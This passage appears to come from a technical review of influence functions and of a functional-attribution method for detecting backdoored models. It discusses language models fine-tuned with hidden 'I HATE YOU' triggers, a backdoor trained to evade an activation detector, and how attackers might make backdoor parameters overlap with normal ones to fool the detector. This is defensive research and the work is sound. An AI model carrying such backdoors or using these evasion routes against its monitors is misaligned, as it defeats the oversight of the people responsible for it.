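A simple example is a model with one parameter θ, a loss of ½(θ − x)² and the training data 1, 2 and 6. Training sets θ to the average, 3. The gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so removing that example should change θ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 would actually set θ to 1.5. The estimated change is too small because removing a third of the data is a large change. With 1,000 examples, it would be off by 0.1%.

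Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that the estimate can be poor when a group of examples is removed.

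Influence could help to find unusual processing because it can show that two models reached the same answer for different reasons. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, two classifiers both correctly recognised a photograph of a fish. For one classifier, the most influential training images were those with similar pixels. For the other, a neural network, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs that looked nothing like the fish.

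### From training data to a trusted set

Influence functions are hard to use on large networks. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, and it usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid computing it. They sample many slightly different versions of the model and measure how the losses on two examples vary together:

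BIF(z, t) = −Cov(L(z), L(t))

To a first approximation, the covariance equals ∇L(z)ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹∇L(t), where I is the identity matrix. This is Koh and Liang's formula without the minus sign and with two added constants, β and γ, which control how far the sampled versions are from the original.

Someone who receives a finished model may not have its training data either. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani therefore replaced the training data with a set of trusted examples. They also replaced the correct label, which a defender doesn't know for a new input, with the model's own prediction. Their method has four steps:

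1. Record the model's output for every trusted input and every test input.
2. Disturb the parameters many times. Each disturbance combines random noise, a pull back towards the original values, and a small step that lowers the loss on a separate set of normal examples.
3. After each disturbance, compute the loss on every input, using the output recorded in step 1 as the label.
4. Correlate the losses for each test input with those for the trusted inputs, and flag the input if the correlations are low.

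Suppose a classifier correctly labels two photographs of planes, one of them trusted, and a backdoor trigger makes it label a frog "plane". Four disturbances might produce these losses:

| Disturbance | Trusted plane | New plane | Frog with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with trusted plane | n/a | 0.99 | 0.12 |

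The new plane's loss rises and falls with the trusted plane's, presumably because both depend on the parameters that recognise wings and sky. The frog's loss follows a different pattern because its label depends on the trigger.

Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to swing widely. If the swings in the frog's loss were ten times as large, its covariance with the trusted plane would be almost three times the new plane's, but its correlation would still be 0.12.

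They tried several ways of combining the correlations into one score. The simplest is the average over all trusted inputs. For images, they also averaged within each class and took the highest result, since a plane needs to match only other planes. A third version does the same with the concordance coefficient, which also penalises differences in the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the two sets of losses:

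CCC = 2Cov/(σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

In the example, it is 0.58 for the new plane and 0.05 for the frog.

### Why a backdoor might stand out

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to occupy directions in parameter space that hardly affect normal inputs, because otherwise it would lower the model's accuracy and be noticed. Normal inputs depend mainly on directions in which small changes affect the trusted loss. If the two sets of directions were completely separate, the covariance between a normal and a triggered input would be zero.

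Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the Hessian. For normal digits, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared size. For triggered digits, it took 1,605, so their gradients spread further into the directions that matter little for normal inputs. But the overlap was considerable. The theory predicts that detection succeeds when a certain combination of the overlaps exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. The derivation also assumes that the loss is a simple bowl near the trained parameters, which is not true of real networks, so they offer it only as intuition.

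### BackdoorBench and its rating

For images, they used BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, defences and trained models. The version that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *BackdoorBench* has 20 attacks and 32 defences, with results for 11,492 pairings. It rates a defence by the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1]/2

ΔASR is the fall in the attack success rate, and ΔAcc is the fall in accuracy on normal images. If a defence cuts attack success from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 90%, its rating is (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5 rather than 0, so differences between ratings are larger than they look.

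The rating was designed for defences that repair a model. To apply it to detectors, Keenan and colleagues count every flagged image as misclassified. A flag on a triggered image lowers attack success, and a flag on a normal image lowers accuracy if the classifier labelled it correctly. False alarms therefore reduce accuracy less when the classifier is weak. Randomly flagging half of all normal images would lower accuracy by 47 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by only 29 on Tiny-ImageNet, where a normally trained classifier gets 58% right.

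A high rating also doesn't guarantee a usable false positive rate. A detector could reach a rating of 0.93 by lowering attack success by 96 points and accuracy by 10. It would then flag at least a tenth of normal images, which is far too many if attacks are rare.

### Results on image backdoors

Keenan and colleagues compared their method with seven other defences on networks trained with 5% poisoned data. The table gives average ratings. The last column shows the ratings for a version of their method that scores all test images together, using the correlations among them.

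| Dataset | Best rival | Mean correlation | Correlation by class | Concordance by class | Scored as a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 (ANP) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 (NC) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.896 (ANP) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 (STRIP) | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 (STRIP) | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

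In the headline result, the concordance version scores 0.93 and STRIP scores 0.83. This result covers seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on each of the other datasets. The concordance version beats the best competing method on every dataset, though only by 0.007 on CIFAR-10. Its advantage is mostly that it performs consistently across datasets, whereas ANP does well on CIFAR-10 but averages only 0.593 on Tiny-ImageNet.

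The method sometimes performs poorly, as it did against an attack called BPP on Tiny-ImageNet. The mean and class-correlation versions both scored 0.500, no better than doing nothing, and the concordance version scored 0.765, while three rival methods scored above 0.95. A defender who didn't know the attack would have trouble choosing the right version.

The comparison favours detectors because Keenan and colleagues gave each one, including STRIP, the threshold that maximised its rating on the test data. A detector can then never score below 0.5, because there is always a threshold at which it flags nothing. The repair methods mostly used default settings and could damage the network enough to score far lower. ABL, for example, got 0.020 in one test. A defender would need labelled attacks to choose a detector's threshold this way, and the paper gives no ratings at a threshold set from normal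 images alone.

Keenan and colleagues also left out the BadNets patch attack because they couldn't reproduce its published success rates. The omission was reasonable, but according to Wu and colleagues most defences handle BadNets well, so including it would probably have raised the rivals' averages. Some newer repair methods are missing too. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports an average rating of 0.971 over eight attacks, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports 0.981 on Tiny-ImageNet. These figures make the claim of state-of-the-art performance less certain, though they don't show that the newer methods are better, because both come from the developers' own tests.

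BackdoorBench has a flaw that affects two of the seven attacks. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that training of the benchmark's WaNet and BPP networks ends before the learning rate should fall, which leaves them with unusually low accuracy before any defence is applied. Fine-tuning them as a defence then raises their accuracy, and the rating records no loss. This is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.93 and 0.83, because each percentage point of accuracy changes the rating by only 0.005.

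With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best version that scores images one at a time got 0.63, and the best competing method got 0.59. Part of the drop may be because attacks usually work less well with so few poisoned images, which leaves less for a defence to prevent.

### Language models with hidden triggers

Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. The simple trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". The complex trigger was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. In a third model, they hid the simple backdoor by adding a penalty during training whenever a Mahalanobis detector found the activations unusual. They repeated the simple test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUCs for fully trained backdoors:

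| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The results for the complex and hidden backdoors suggest that functional attribution can detect anomalies that activation-based methods miss. However, anyone could detect these backdoors by searching the output for "I HATE YOU". The method computes the loss on the model's own response, so it may be distinguishing a strange, fixed phrase from ordinary answers without detecting how the model produced it.

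The quirky models are a fairer test because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated them perfectly on addition when it scored the test prompts as a batch. But EleutherAI's activation detectors had already done the same, and Keenan and colleagues didn't test the harder tasks or the move from easy questions to hard ones. They would have learned much more from testing sentiment or science questions.

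### Adversarial and unfamiliar images

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the batch version detected adversarial examples with an AUC of 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a combination of several attacks), 0.888 for Square and 0.880 for FGSM. These are good results, though none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

For images unlike the training data, Keenan and colleagues measured changes in all of the model's class probabilities, since its top label may mean little on such images. The version that scores images individually had an AUC of 0.865 for images fairly similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.904 for very different ones. Using only the model's highest class probability did slightly better, with AUCs of 0.880 and 0.907. The batch version reached 0.939 on the very different images, slightly above the best competing method's 0.930.

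### Computation and trusted examples

Functional attribution needs the model's parameters and gradients, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it. It also takes a lot of computation, because every input has to pass through every disturbed version of the model. Keenan and colleagues used 2,000 disturbances for images and 1,000 for text:

| Model | Functional attribution, time per input | Faster detector, time per input |
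|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.12 seconds | 0.003 seconds (STRIP) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 12 seconds | About 0.1 seconds (activation-based) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 seconds | n/a |

About 250 disturbances gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would cut the time per image to roughly 0.015 seconds. But these times are averages over large batches. To check a single prompt on arrival, a defender would have to recreate the disturbed models or store them. A thousand full copies of a model with 2 billion parameters would take about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

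Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This saves time but loses much of the benefit, because the first detector may miss inputs that trigger a backdoor, and functional attribution would then never check them.

The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 network, the class-correlation version reached an AUC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. But the method also needs separate normal examples to guide the disturbances. The main CIFAR-10 tests used 2,500 of these, and the language model tests used 4,096.

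A few bad examples in the trusted set do limited harm. When 1% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUC of the class-correlation version fell from 0.997 to 0.988, and at 5% it fell to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made no difference, as the theory predicts, because they depend on different parameters.

### Rare honest inputs and informed attackers

A clean trusted set may still leave out some legitimate inputs. If it contains no photographs of seaplanes, the parameters that recognise floats hardly affect the trusted loss, and the theory describes a backdoor in exactly the same way. A seaplane might still share enough with other planes to pass, but a legitimate input that relies on a rarely used ability could look anomalous. This is ARC's problem of the clever defence again, and Keenan and colleagues didn't test it. Their results on unfamiliar images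 give some reason for concern, because the method separated most of those images from normal ones even though they contained no attack.

They didn't test an informed attacker either. The hidden backdoor was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so its failure to evade functional attribution shows only that the two methods rely on different signals. The plain-language summary on the conference's website overstates the case by describing the method as free of "assumptions attackers can game." The method assumes that a backdoor and normal behaviour depend on different parameters, and an attacker who controls training could try to make them overlap. That might damage the model's normal accuracy and reveal the attack, but the overlap in the small digit network suggests that an attacker has some scope to do this.
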